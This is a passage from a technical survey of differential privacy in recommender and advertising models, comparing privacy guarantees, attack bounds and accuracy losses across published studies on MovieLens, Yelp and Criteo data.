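Sampling and clipping by person does better than group accounting when a person's records differ from each other. Suppose someone has 25 ratings whose gradients all have length C and are at right angles to each other. Their sum has length 5C, so clipping that person's total at 5C loses nothing, and the noise only has to hide 5C. Group accounting has to assume a sum of 25C. If the gradients all pointed the same way, the sum would be 25C and clipping by person would not have this advantage. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues,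 in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, found a similar pattern in language models. Sampling by person worked better when users had diverse examples, while sampling single examples, with tight accounting, worked better in some other settings. Most people's viewing is varied, which suggests that a recommender should usually sample and clip by person.

### Extraction and reconstruction

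An attacker who tries to recover a record has to find it among many possibilities, which is harder than confirming a guess. Let κ be the success rate of the best guess that ignores the model. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) proved that, when δ = 0,

Pr[attacker recovers the record] ≤ κ · e^ε.

If the service had trained without the record, the model would contain no information about it, and the attacker would guess correctly with probability at most κ. Adding the record can multiply the probability of any outcome, including a correct guess, by at most e^ε.

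For example, suppose an attacker knows all of Ana's ratings except one, and believes the missing film is equally likely to be any of 10,000. With ε = 1 per rating, the attacker's chance of naming it rises from 0.01% to at most 0.03%. The limit is 1.5% at ε = 5 and reaches 100% only at about ε = 9.2. So a budget that guarantees almost nothing about membership can still rule out most extraction. The protection weakens quickly if the attacker has a shortlist. With ten candidates, the limit reaches 100% at about ε = 2.3. Popular films are also easier to guess, because their κ is higher.

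These limits apply to each record. Across a million such ratings, blind guessing would recover about 100, and an attack at ε = 3 could recover at most about 2,000 on average.

Calculations for the actual algorithm again give stronger limits. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) gave an attacker ten candidate images, one of which was in the training data. At ε = 4, the simple formula puts no limit on the attacker's success rate. Their bound was about 20% when each training step sampled 1% of the data and about 35% when each step sampled 99%. Their best attack succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, respectively. Training runs with the same ε can therefore differ considerably in how well they resist reconstruction.

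An attacker's chance of guessing correctly without the release can matter even more. Kulynych and colleagues examined state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6. In the worst case, the release could raise an attacker's success in guessing a personal attribute by 52 percentage points. For an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000, it could add less than 0.001 percentage points.

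### What differential privacy does not hide

Differential privacy limits only what a model reveals about someone because it was trained on their data. Suppose a shop's recommender learns that 90% of customers who buy two particular products also buy a blood-sugar monitor. An attacker who knows that Chloe bought the first two can infer with 90% confidence that she bought the monitor. The inference works equally well if the shop never trained on Chloe's data, so even a very small ε does not prevent it. Yeom and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of leakage by subtracting the attacker's success on the general population from the success on members, which gives zero here. Chloe might still reasonably object, but the remedy would be to restrict what the shop predicts, since more noise in training would help only by preventing the model from learning the pattern at all.

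Joint differential privacy also does not limit what Ana's own recommendations reveal about her to anyone who sees them, such as a housemate. Recommenders built on large language models make this problem more direct, because their prompts may include the user's history. He and colleagues treat attacks on that history as a separate kind of membership inference, since the record is in the prompt and may never have been in the training data. Noise added during training does not protect records in the prompt.

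### What theory says about regularisation

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's average error on new data and its average error on its training data. Regularisation usually narrows it. Yeom and colleagues connected the gap to privacy by analysing a simple attack. If the error, or loss, on any record is at most B, the attacker looks up the loss on the candidate and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. The average rate of that answer is the average new-data loss divided by B for non-members, and the average training loss divided by B for members. The attacker's advantage is the difference:

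TPR − FPR = generalisation gap / B.

Suppose a recommender ranks 60% of its training interactions in the top ten, but only 52% of comparable interactions outside the training data. If a miss counts as a loss of 1 and a hit as 0, the gap in average loss is 8 percentage points. An attacker who guesses that every hit was in the training data has an advantage (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) equal to that gap, so a regulariser that narrows the gap to 2 points also cuts the advantage to 2 points. No other rule can do better if the attacker sees only hits and misses and applies the same rule to every candidate. A large gap therefore guarantees that some attack works, which is a good reason to regularise.

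An attacker can identify members of the training set even when the average loss is the same for members and non-members. If the loss is 0.5 on every member, and 0 or 1 with equal probability on each non-member, both averages are 0.5. But an attacker who checks whether the loss is exactly 0.5 will always tell the two groups apart correctly.

Averages also hide unusual records. Suppose Ana is the only person who has rated an obscure documentary, and gave it m stars. Under the matrix factorisation objective with an L2 penalty, the best vector for the film is

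v = m·u / (‖u‖² + λ),

where u is Ana's own vector. Without her rating, the best v is exactly zero. Anyone who can read the item vectors can therefore tell whether the rating was there, and can also read off the direction of Ana's taste. If her vector is (2.5, 0.5) and she gave the film 5 stars, then v is about (0.76, 0.15) with λ = 10 and (0.012, 0.002) with λ = 1,000. A stronger penalty makes v shorter, but it still points the same way and still differs from zero, unless the penalty is so strong that it wipes out Ana's vector as well. In a dataset of a million ratings, this one record has almost no effect on the generalisation gap. Differential privacy at ε = 1 would rule out such a leak, because its limit applies to every record separately.

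Yeom and colleagues also constructed a sabotaged training algorithm with almost the same generalisation gap as the original. It plants secret responses in the model, so that an accomplice can identify nearly every training record by querying it. This attack requires whoever trains the model to be malicious, so the documentary example is the more realistic concern for an honest service.

There is a theoretical argument that ordinary training protects people without added noise. An attacker who does not know the other records in a batch cannot subtract their gradients, which therefore act as noise. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023) proved in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* that, for one training step with a large batch, the attack again amounts to telling apart two bell curves. For a typical record, the centres of the curves are about √(d/n) standard deviations apart, where d is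 the number of model parameters and n is the number of records in the batch. They trained the last layer of an image classifier, which had 650 parameters, and calculated that the distance for the whole run was no more than 0.86 without added noise. An attacker could then reach at most 67% accuracy on a balanced test.

The result depends on assumptions that differential privacy does not need. The attacker must not know the other training records or be able to plant any. The candidate must be a typical draw from the same population, and its gradient must not be too unusual. The error rates are averages over candidates. The extension from one step to a full training run is only a loose bound, and Leemann and colleagues say it needs further work.

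Recommenders fit these assumptions badly. In the filtered MovieLens data, giving each user a vector of eight numbers already takes about 48,000 parameters. With batches of 256, √(d/n) is about 14, large enough for an attacker to be right practically every time. The formula is only a rough guide here, because each rating changes just a few rows of the embedding tables. But this sparsity can also expose a rating. If Ana's is the only rating of the documentary in a batch, no other rating contributes to the film's gradient to mask hers.

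## Accuracy lost on public rating and review data

Most measurements of how much accuracy recommenders lose to privacy come from public datasets of film ratings, business reviews and book ratings. Researchers train the same model with and without noise and compare the two on held-out data. Parsarad and Wagner did this for four recommenders, once with DP-SGD and once with local noise.

### Four recommenders under two kinds of noise

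Besides the filtered MovieLens-1M data described earlier, Parsarad and Wagner used Yelp reviews of businesses in Arizona. The 9,872 Yelp users rated about 18 of the 7,156 businesses each, so the data contain only 0.24% of all possible ratings, compared with 4.22% for MovieLens.

The four models were NCF, BPR, a VAE and a plain matrix factorisation trained on squared error, which they call SVD. For each combination of model, dataset and kind of noise, they searched over batch sizes, learning rates, clipping norms, weight penalties and vector lengths, and kept the settings with the best NDCG on validation data. Training stopped after six epochs without improvement, or after 400 epochs at the latest. They ran NCF six times per setting, the VAE on MovieLens five times, SVD and BPR on MovieLens three times, and everything else twice. Two runs give little information about random variation, but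 the experiments already took roughly 64,000 GPU hours.

NCF did best, losing less than 10% of its NDCG@10 with DP-SGD at ε ≈ 1. On MovieLens it scored about 0.6 even at ε ≈ 0.1, much the same as at larger privacy budgets, and on Yelp it scored above 0.4 at ε ≈ 1. SVD and BPR lost more, with BPR reaching about 0.4 on both datasets at ε between 1 and 10. The VAE was the most sensitive to noise, but it scored badly on Yelp even without noise, so its Yelp result is weak evidence of how private training affects accuracy.

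The same ε covers a single rating in NCF, BPR and SVD, but normally covers all of a user's ratings in a VAE, which is much harder to achieve. The batch size on Yelp may also have hurt the VAE. With DP-SGD it was 10,000, which is more than the number of users, and training stopped after about 11 epochs. If each example was one user, each epoch was a single update on everyone's data, so the VAE received only about 11 updates, very few for a neural network, and random sampling added no protection. The VAE's poor results may therefore be due more to the stricter guarantee and short training run than to its design.

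Parsarad and Wagner ran no attacks. They measured privacy only by ε, so their results show how much accuracy is lost for a given privacy guarantee, but not how much an attacker could have learned from the models, with or without noise.

### Randomised response

The local noise in these experiments comes from randomised response, described earlier. A device reports a yes-or-no fact, such as whether Ana liked a film, truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and falsely with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). A "yes" is then e^ε times as likely from someone who liked the film as from someone who didn't, the largest ratio that local differential privacy allows. At ε = 1 the two probabilities are 73% and 27%.

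In recommender data, the coin flip adds many false ratings because most entries are blank. The average MovieLens user in this study has about 111 training ratings and 3,147 blanks. At ε = 1, the device would keep about 81 of the ratings and add about 850 false ones. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that Parsarad and Wagner adopted. To save computation, this version samples only one blank for each real rating and applies the coin flip to the real ratings and the sampled blanks. The noisy history then contains about 81 real ratings and only 30 false ones.

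This shortcut weakens the guarantee considerably. The odds that a randomly chosen film is in the user's history are 111 to 3,147, or about 0.035. If the film appears in the noisy history, the odds rise to 81 to 30, or 2.7. This is an increase by a factor of about 77, whereas ε = 1 allows a factor of only 2.7, so the actual guarantee corresponds to ε ≈ 4.3. At a nominal ε of 0.1, it corresponds to ε ≈ 3.4.

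Parsarad and Wagner give the same two probabilities but add that their approach perturbs only positive feedback. Taken literally, that would mean the noisy data contain only films the user really rated, which is impossible under any finite ε. On either reading, at least half of the real records are kept, however small ε is. That would explain why accuracy under local noise varied so little with ε, and why it was higher than under DP-SGD for SVD on both datasets, for BPR on Yelp and for the VAE on MovieLens.

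Parsarad and Wagner warn that even a full version of randomised response has an ε that is hard to compare with DP-SGD's. An attacker can learn as much as the ε of randomised response allows just by assuming the noisy record is true, whereas someone who sees only a model trained with DP-SGD usually learns much less than its ε allows.

### Why NCF seems to lose so little

A recommender can get a decent average score by recommending popular items to everyone, and item popularity is easy to publish with differential privacy. To protect single ratings at ε = 0.1, a service could add random noise of typical size 10 to each film's rating count. This would hardly change the order of films with thousands of ratings. A model that had stopped personalising and only recommended popular films would therefore look very robust to noise.

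Several of Parsarad and Wagner's other measurements suggest that private NCF moved in this direction. Coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's list, fell substantially when they trained NCF with DP-SGD. Popularity lift compares the popularity of recommended items with that of the items in users' histories. At weak privacy levels, it was higher for private NCF than for NCF without noise. On Yelp, NCF's lists also matched users' interests badly. The divergence between the business categories in a user's history and those in the user's list was above 3, compared with below 1 for every other combination of model and dataset. Parsarad and Wagner think this is probably because NCF gets its high NDCG by heavily favouring popular items.

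They also calculated NDCG separately for the most popular 20% of items and for the rest. Across the four models, NDCG for popular items improved as ε increased, while for the other items it was low at every ε and hardly changed. The noise had little effect on the less popular items because the models ranked them badly even without it.

Parsarad and Wagner do not compare NCF with a plain list of the most popular items, so it is unclear how much personalisation NCF retained. They also do not state whether the models ranked the whole catalogue or a small random sample of it, which makes a score of 0.6 hard to interpret.

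NCF may also have had an advantage because it trained for fewer epochs. With DP-SGD it stopped after an average of 18 epochs on MovieLens and 8 on Yelp, while SVD and BPR ran for all 400. Each epoch uses some of the privacy budget, so by the square-root rule for DP-SGD, 400 epochs need nearly five times as much noise per step as 18 for the same ε. SVD and BPR might have done better with a limit of 20 epochs and less noise. Parsarad and Wagner suggest that deep networks may tolerate noise better than matrix factorisation does, but their experiments cannot separate that explanation from the difference in training time.

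The loss of under 10% is still a useful measure of the drop in average ranking quality when the guarantee covers single ratings, but the loss may be larger for some kinds of user.

### Users with unusual tastes

Parsarad and Wagner divided users by the share of popular items in their histories. Niche users have less than 50%, blockbuster users have more than 85%, and diverse users are in between. Niche users had the lowest NDCG for every model and dataset, and raising ε soon stopped improving it. With NCF and DP-SGD, their NDCG was about 0.4 on MovieLens and 0.3 on Yelp, while diverse users reached about 0.7. With the VAE, NDCG for niche users was close to zero.

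The effect of noise on popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more than users' histories justify, depended on ε. With DP-SGD at small ε, popularity lift often became negative, meaning that the recommended items were less popular than the ones users had chosen. Parsarad and Wagner regard this as a side effect of lost accuracy. Noise makes it harder for the model to distinguish popular items from obscure ones, so obscure items appear more often, but not necessarily ones the user would like. At larger ε the bias returned. For niche users, popularity lift rose above 2.5 with both NCF and SVD, so the recommended items were more than 3.5 times as popular as the ones in those users' histories.

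In Parsarad and Wagner's experiments, local noise left popularity lift close to its original level. Using the same kind of noise, Müllner and colleagues found in 2024 that popularity bias increased as ε fell, and that it increased most for users who prefer unpopular items. They tested a neural matrix factorisation model, a graph network and a VAE on film, music and grocery data. The results may differ because the two studies used mostly different models, or because Müllner and colleagues chose their training settings on data without noise, whereas Parsarad and Wagner retuned the models for each kind of noise.

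Müllner and colleagues also found that, at ε = 0.1, the noise changed the top ten for more than 99.99% of users. This count includes lists with only one changed item, and retraining a model often changes an item or two anyway, so the size of the change is more informative. At the same ε, the lists with and without noise shared, on average, roughly three items in the best case and fewer than one in the worst.

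### Protecting everything a person has rated

Parsarad and Wagner leave user-level privacy to future work, but others have studied it for matrix factorisation. Work on private recommenders goes back to 2009, when Frank McSherry and Ilya Mironov adapted algorithms from the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. The private alternating least squares method of Chien and colleagues is much more accurate, and it works quite differently from DP-SGD.

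In matrix factorisation, if the item vectors are fixed, an exact formula gives the best user vectors, and vice versa. Ordinary alternating least squares (ALS) alternates between these two calculations until the vectors barely change.

In the private version, each round starts with the users. The system computes each person's vector from that person's own ratings and the current item vectors, without noise, and shortens the vector if it exceeds a fixed length. Next, for each item j, it adds up two statistics over the people who rated the item:

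H_j = λI + Σ u_i u_iᵀ and w_j = Σ M_ij u_i,

where u_i is person i's vector, M_ij is the rating and λ is the strength of the L2 penalty. H_j is a small matrix that describes the tastes of the people who rated the item, and w_j describes how their ratings vary with those tastes. Without privacy, the new item vector would be H_j⁻¹w_j. The private version adds Gaussian noise to both statistics and then solves the same equation. (It also replaces any negative eigenvalues of the noisy matrix with zero. Chien and colleagues found that accuracy was terrible without this correction.)

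In the toy table, two people have rated the romantic thriller. Ana's vector is (2.5, 0.5), Ben's is (1, 2), and both gave the film a 3. If we ignore the penalty and the limit on length, w is 3 × (2.5, 0.5) + 3 × (1, 2) = (10.5, 7.5), and H has 7.25 and 4.25 on its diagonal and 3.25 elsewhere. Solving the equation gives (1, 1), the film's vector in the original example. If noise changes w to (11.5, 6.5), the result is about (1.37, 0.48), which is far from the correct vector. But if a thousand people like Ana and a thousand like Ben had rated the film, both statistics would be a thousand times larger, and the same noise would move the vector by about 0.0005.

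To limit how much the noise has to hide, Chien and colleagues use at most k ratings per person. For T rounds, they prove that the following noise level is sufficient:

σ = √(2kT(ε + ln(1/δ))) / ε.

Using four times as many ratings per person requires twice as much noise. In most of the tests, the best cap was 50 or 60 ratings per person and the best number of rounds was two or three, compared with 15 for ordinary alternating least squares (ALS).

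On MovieLens-10M, which has ten million ratings, Chien and colleagues found that capping the number of ratings kept per person reduced accuracy even before any noise was added. The cap alone increased the root mean squared error (RMSE) of predicted ratings, where lower is better, from 0.785 to 0.812. The choice of which ratings to keep also affects accuracy. Random selection makes popular films even more dominant, because people with few ratings have mostly rated popular films and lose few ratings to the cap. Chien and colleagues instead kept ratings of the least popular films each person had rated, according to a noisy count. At ε = 10, this reduced the RMSE from 0.870 to 0.854.

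At ε = 1, the best results on MovieLens-10M came from learning vectors for only the 5% of films with the most ratings, which account for more than half of all ratings. For every other film, the system predicted the user's own average rating, which cannot help the user choose between those films because it is the same for all of them.

The table gives results on MovieLens-10M and MovieLens-20M. The MovieLens-20M test measures Recall@20, the share of a user's held-back films that appear in the top 20 (or the share out of 20, if more than 20 films were held back). The percentages in brackets compare the private model with ALS without privacy, which has an RMSE of 0.785 and a previously published recall of 0.360. The second column gives the highest accuracy any attacker could reach on a balanced test of whether a person was in the training data. This limit follows from ε and δ because the noise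 is Gaussian and the method does not rely on random sampling for privacy.

| ε per person | Attack accuracy limit | RMSE, MovieLens-10M | Films with learned vectors | Recall@20, MovieLens-20M | Films with learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.940 (+20%) | 5% | 0.312 (−13%) | 5% |
| 5 | 68% | 0.873 (+11%) | 40% | 0.333 (−8%) | 10% |
| 10 | 81% | 0.853 (+9%) | 50% | 0.337 (−6%) | 5% |
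| 20 | 94% | 0.837 (+7%) | 60% | 0.344 (−4%) | 5% |

A 13% loss of recall is a good result for a strong guarantee that covers a person's whole history. However, Chien and colleagues also cite a more sophisticated autoencoder without privacy that reached a recall of 0.414, and the loss at ε = 1 is 25% compared with that model. The privacy budgets don't include the privacy lost in choosing the settings. Because the guarantee is joint, the limits on attack accuracy don't apply to an attacker who sees the person's own recommendations.

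The main comparison was with private Frank-Wolfe, from *Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited*. This method builds the table of predicted ratings one simple pattern at a time, adding noise to the search for each pattern. On the 400 most popular films in MovieLens-10M, private ALS had an RMSE 7% to 11.6% lower than private Frank-Wolfe, and matched it with only 23% of the users. McSherry and Mironov's method did worse on this test than predicting the average rating for everything.

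Private ALS also has the better theoretical error bound, at least if ratings are missing at random and a few numbers per user and item are enough to describe the whole table. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of users multiplied by ε, so doubling the number of users halves the bound, or allows half the ε for the same bound. For private Frank-Wolfe, halving the bound takes 32 times as many users. Real ratings are not missing at random, but the results of private ALS on the MovieLens data still improved as Chien and colleagues added users. This is a reason to expect a smaller loss of accuracy at a large company than on a public dataset.

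### Why private ALS can beat DP-SGD

DP-SGD adds noise at each of thousands of small steps, whereas private ALS needs only a few rounds. Each round uses all the retained ratings and solves exactly for the best item vectors, given the noisy statistics. User vectors receive no noise of their own, and the noise in one item's vector does not directly affect another item's vector within the same round.

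*Private Learning with Public Features* (Krichene, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2024) reports results for DP-SGD with user-level privacy on the same two tests used by Chien and colleagues, who did not include DP-SGD. Training all parameters together with DP-SGD gave a Recall@20 of 0.206 on MovieLens-20M at ε = 20, while private ALS reached 0.312 at ε = 1. On MovieLens-10M, this form of DP-SGD had a higher error at ε = 20 than the other methods had at ε = 5.

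Much of DP-SGD's disadvantage seems to come from training the user and item vectors together. Krichene and colleagues also tried a hybrid that computes user vectors exactly, as private ALS does, and uses DP-SGD only for the item vectors. With some extra information about the films, the hybrid was more accurate than private ALS on MovieLens-10M. A designer using DP-SGD for a recommender with user-level privacy should therefore probably compute the user vectors separately.

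Private ALS is less flexible than DP-SGD because it relies on squared error. With that loss, the two statistics for an item are enough to compute its vector, so the system needs to add noise only to them. BPR, NCF and click predictors use other loss functions, which have no such fixed summary. Krichene and colleagues describe an extension that approximates other convex losses with squared error, but they have not tested it.

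### Helping rare items

Each person's privacy budget has to cover every film they have rated, and splitting it equally wastes some of it, because one person's rating matters more to an obscure documentary than to a film with thousands of ratings. In *Multi-Task Differential Privacy Under Distribution Skew*, Krichene, Jain and colleagues (2023) give every rating a weight instead of keeping or dropping it. The squares of each person's weights can add up to at most a fixed budget. For private least squares, they prove that the error bound for an item with n ratings and weight ω is proportional to 1/(ω²n). If this budget were the only constraint, the best weights would be proportional to n^(−1/4). A person's rating of a film with 20 ratings would then count about 3.5 times as much as their rating of a film with 3,000. The rating counts also have to be private, so the system uses noisy estimates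 of them.

In tests on MovieLens, the weights outperformed private ALS with its bias towards rare films. Quality improved visibly on tail items and changed little on head items.

Public information about items, such as a film's genre, director and cast, also helps. In the 2024 experiments of Krichene and colleagues, a small neural network computes each film's vector from such information, including some 58,000 names of people who worked on the films. A documentary with few ratings can then benefit from the ratings of other films by the same director. The system still adds noise to the two statistics for each film, because they depend on who watched it, which is private. It adds this noise once per update of the item side and reuses the noisy statistics for every training step of the network, so the noise does not have to increase with the number of steps.

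On MovieLens-10M, this reduced RMSE by 0.025 at ε = 1 and by 0.012 at ε = 20, compared with the earlier method in *Private Matrix Factorization with Public Item Features*. Researchers treat an improvement of 0.004 on this test as significant. The gain on MovieLens-20M was smaller. All methods that used film information did better than private ALS on MovieLens-10M, and the network's advantage was largest for rare films.

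The benefit depends on how the training uses the information. On MovieLens-20M, the same film information made the hybrid with DP-SGD less accurate. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter of the network, including one vector for each director and actor, even though the films' credits are public. It also took about a hundred times as long to train on MovieLens-10M. The method that uses noisy statistics works best for catalogues with many ratings per item, because the number of statistics grows with the number of distinct items.

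### Adding noise only to the most revealing ratings

Another way to preserve accuracy is to add noise to only part of the data. In *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy*, Müllner, Kowald and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop an attacker from guessing a user's gender or age from their ratings. They score each item by how much more common it is in one group's histories than in the other's. They then add noise only to the share of each user's ratings that most strongly indicates the user's own group. The noise replaces each of these ratings, with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), with a random rating of a random other item.

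They combined this with MetaMF, a matrix factorisation model in which an extra network generates some of each user's parameters from patterns shared by all users. On MovieLens-1M, with noise on all ratings at ε = 0.1, MetaMF's average error in predicted ratings rose from 0.686 to 0.757 stars, or 10.4%. When they switched off learning in the extra network, the error rose from 0.701 to 0.777, or 10.8%. The full model was more accurate with or without noise. Its error rose by a slightly smaller percentage at ε = 0.1, but by a larger one at ε = 3 (1.9% compared with 0.9%).

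Strangely, noise at ε = 2 reduced MetaMF's error by 37% on a second dataset, of book ratings. Müllner and colleagues attribute this to the noise acting as a regulariser. But the noise replaced only 12% of the ratings at ε = 2, and at ε = 3, where it replaced 5%, the error barely changed. It seems at least as likely that the model without noise was badly tuned.

To measure privacy, Müllner and colleagues trained a neural network to guess users' gender from the MovieLens ratings after adding noise. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for women and men, was 74.3% on the original data and only fell to 71.8% when all ratings received noise at ε = 0.1. The attack did worst when noise covered only the most stereotypical 70% of each user's ratings. The other 30% mostly point towards the other gender, so leaving them unchanged makes a history look more neutral, whereas noise on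 everything removes these misleading ratings too. The loss of recommendation accuracy depended on how many ratings received noise, with no systematic difference between selecting them by stereotype and selecting them at random. Targeted noise therefore gave more accurate recommendations than noise on all ratings and hid gender better from this attacker. Müllner and colleagues note that a different attacker might do better.

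In exchange, 30% of each person's ratings have no privacy guarantee. The nominal ε of 0.1 does not hold for the other 70% either. A film the user rated stays in the history with a probability of 52%, while each of the roughly 3,500 films the user has not rated has a probability of about 0.013% of replacing it. A film in the noisy history is therefore thousands of times as likely to come from a real rating of that film as from a given rating of another film, which corresponds to an ε above 8. Adding noise to all the ratings barely hindered the attack, which is unsurprising because more than half of the real ratings were still in place. The method also needs each user's gender or age to decide which ratings to change, so the service must collect the information it is trying to hide.

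## Cost in advertising models and very large embedding tables

Some of the largest recommender systems select advertisements, and they are harder to train privately than models that predict film ratings. Few ad impressions lead to a click or a purchase, and each impression uses only a few rows of very large embedding tables. Researchers commonly considered DP-SGD infeasible for such models, except with privacy budgets too large to give much protection, until Denison and colleagues ran the first systematic test on advertising data.

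### Predicting clicks and conversions

The public part of the test used about 40 million impressions from the advertising company Criteo. Each has 13 numerical features, 26 categorical ones and a label that records whether the person clicked. Denison and colleagues trained a model with about 78 million parameters on the earliest 80% of the data and tested it on the latest 10%. Without privacy, its AUC loss was 0.1943. On a proprietary dataset, they also predicted whether a click leads to a conversion, such as a purchase, and how many conversions follow. DP-SGD increased the loss on the three tasks by these percentages:

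| ε per example | Click (AUC loss) | Conversion (AUC loss) | Number of conversions (Poisson loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 10.0% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 9.5% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.6% | 68.2% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 7.3% | 60.6% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 5.8% | 41.2% |

For clicks, the AUC fell from 0.806 to 0.774 at ε = 0.5, a drop of about 4%. At ε = 50, a budget that guarantees practically nothing, it still fell by 1.3%, which is 13 times the drop described as costly in the industry warning mentioned earlier (0.1%). Such a large budget requires little noise, so noise is probably not the main cause. Clipping still biases the gradients, and the private models used a simpler optimiser than the baseline.

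The percentage increases in loss are far larger for conversion counts, but they are hard to interpret. If the model predicts e^f conversions and the true number is y, the loss is e^f − y·f, which omits a term, ln(y!), that does not depend on the model. Including it would change the baseline loss, and therefore every percentage, without changing the predictions. The ratio of the extra losses at two values of ε would stay the same. The extra loss at ε = 0.5 was 2.4 times that at ε = 50, compared with 2.9 times for clicks, so conversion counts may not be unusually sensitive to noise.

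The unit of privacy in all three tasks is one example, so somebody who saw 50 of the advertisements has a much weaker guarantee than the one in the table. The privacy budgets for the click task also exclude the tuning mentioned earlier, in which Denison and colleagues tried up to 12 combinations of settings at each ε.

### Tuning, training time and the amount of data

Settings that work well without privacy can work poorly with DP-SGD. Denison and colleagues got a much lower AUC when they reused the baseline's optimiser and learning rate than when they retuned them. Batch size and training time also mattered. The failed run mentioned earlier, with ε = 0.5 and C = 30, used batches of 1,024 for 8 epochs. With batches of 16,384 and 64 epochs, the same ε and C gave an AUC of 0.774, so larger batches make a higher clipping norm usable.

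Denison and colleagues regained some accuracy by averaging the gradients of a few examples before clipping. In the earlier example of clipping bias, gradients of 0.5, 0.5 and −3 cancelled out after each was clipped to a length of 1. Averaging them first gives about −0.67, which has the right sign and needs no clipping. But groups of three need three times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee, so only small groups helped.

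The measured accuracy loss from privacy also depends on how long the model is trained. Chua, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features*, repeated the click test with almost the same baseline. With at most three epochs, DP-SGD increased the AUC loss by 22.1% at ε = 1 and by 17.0% at ε = 50. With 64 epochs, the increase at ε = 1 was only 9.7%. Longer training therefore helped much more than raising ε from 1 to 50, even though extra epochs require more noise per step. They could not train this long on a large proprietary dataset, where they stopped at three epochs.

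More training data does not guarantee a smaller loss of accuracy. *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models* (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used Criteo's full log of more than four billion impressions, training on 18 days and testing on the next six. DP-SGD reached an AUC of 0.732 at ε = 1 and 0.736 at ε = 8, compared with 0.785 without privacy. It therefore raised AUC loss (1 − AUC) by about 25% and 23%, well above the increase Denison and colleagues found with a hundredth of the data. The batch size of 2,048 may partly explain the difference, as Denison and colleagues used 65,536 for their final click results. The small gap between ε = 1 and ε = 8 also suggests that clipping or too little training limited accuracy more than noise did.

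### Protecting only the sensitive parts of an example

An attacker may already know some features of an advertising example, such as the website and the time of day. Other features are more sensitive, such as whether the person had put the product in a shopping cart. Chua and colleagues designed a hybrid method that protects only the sensitive features and the label.

The first phase leaves out the sensitive features and trains the rest of the model with ordinary SGD on noisy labels. Randomised response keeps each label with probability p and flips it otherwise. If L(ŷ) is the model's loss on the noisy label ŷ, training minimises

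( p·L(ŷ) − (1 − p)·L(1 − ŷ) ) / (2p − 1),

which equals the loss on the true label when averaged over the coin flips. The second phase trains the whole model with DP-SGD. The first phase receives 60% of ε, up to a maximum of 3, and the second phase receives the rest.

At a total ε of 5, p is 95% and the correction is slight. At a total ε of 1, p is 65%, and the formula gives the noisy label a weight of 2.2 and the opposite label a weight of −1.2, so each wrong label distorts training considerably. This fits the results on click data with 64 epochs of DP-SGD. The hybrid increased the AUC loss by less than DP-SGD alone at ε = 3 (6.4% compared with 7.9%), but by more at ε = 1 (12.9% compared with 9.7%).

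The hybrid's guarantee does not limit membership inference. It applies to datasets that contain the same impressions and differ only in the sensitive features and labels, and the hybrid's first phase trains on the other features without protecting them. An attacker might therefore learn that Ana's impression was in the training data, although the guarantee limits what they can learn about whether she bought the product.

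Protecting only the labels can reduce accuracy very little. In *Privacy Preserving Conversion Modeling in Data Clean Room*, a 2025 paper, the AUC fell by 0.5% at ε = 3 and 0.2% at ε = 5 when training corrected for the noisy labels. Without the correction, it fell by 8.3% and 2.1%, and the calibration ratio at ε = 3 was 4.0, where 1.0 is ideal. Rare conversions would explain such a high ratio. If 1.5% of examples are conversions and randomised response flips 4.7% of all labels, false conversions outnumber true ones by more than three to one, and a model trained on these labels without correction predicts about four times as many conversions as actually occur.

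The benefit of leaving some features unprotected depends on the data. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) tested a logistic regression on Criteo data and found that accuracy could improve when the privacy guarantee excluded the numerical features. However, a few steps of ordinary DP-SGD after pre-training worked better there than the paper's own algorithm for this setting.

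### The cost of protecting a person

Chua and colleagues also measured how much user-level privacy reduces model performance, using a Criteo dataset of 16 million impressions over 30 days. They kept at most k examples per person and used group privacy, so the ε for each example can be only about 1/k of the ε for the person. The table shows the increase in AUC loss, first for DP-SGD and then for the hybrid method.

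| ε per person | 1 example | 2 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4% / 11.4% | 13.9% / 12.0% | 19.3% / 13.9% | 21.8% / 15.2% |
| 3 | 8.8% / 4.0% | 10.1% / 4.3% | 13.3% / 4.6% | 14.9% / 5.2% |
| 10 | 7.2% / 2.9% | 8.0% / 3.0% | 10.3% / 3.1% | 11.6% / 3.3% |
| 50 | 5.4% / 2.7% | 6.6% / 2.7% | 8.0% / 2.9% | 9.9% / 3.1% |

DP-SGD did best with a single example per person at every privacy budget. More examples give the model more to learn from, but the extra noise they require outweighed this benefit. The penalty for using ten examples would probably be smaller with sampling and clipping by person.

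At ε = 1, DP-SGD lost less accuracy with user-level privacy and one example per person (12.4%) than with example-level privacy on the full dataset (15.1%), even though user-level privacy is the stronger guarantee. The training time can explain this. The user-level runs all had the same number of steps, so the small dataset with one example per person received up to ten passes, while the runs on the full dataset stopped after three at most. The table is therefore useful for comparing caps on examples per person, but it does not show how much more accuracy is lost with user-level than with example-level privacy.

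Both the hybrid and the user-level tests also depend on an arbitrary choice of sensitive features, because Criteo's older datasets do not explain what their features mean. *CriteoPrivateAds* (Sebbar, Odic and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a dataset of 100 million impressions over 30 days, whose more than 100 features are grouped by the access that a privacy-conscious browser would allow. The paper reports only baselines without privacy, so its results do not show how much DP-SGD would reduce accuracy on these data.

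The dataset can give biased results for user-level privacy. It is a sample of impressions rather than people, so the number of impressions per person differs from real traffic. User identifiers also change every day, so a per-user cap can cover only one day of a person's activity.

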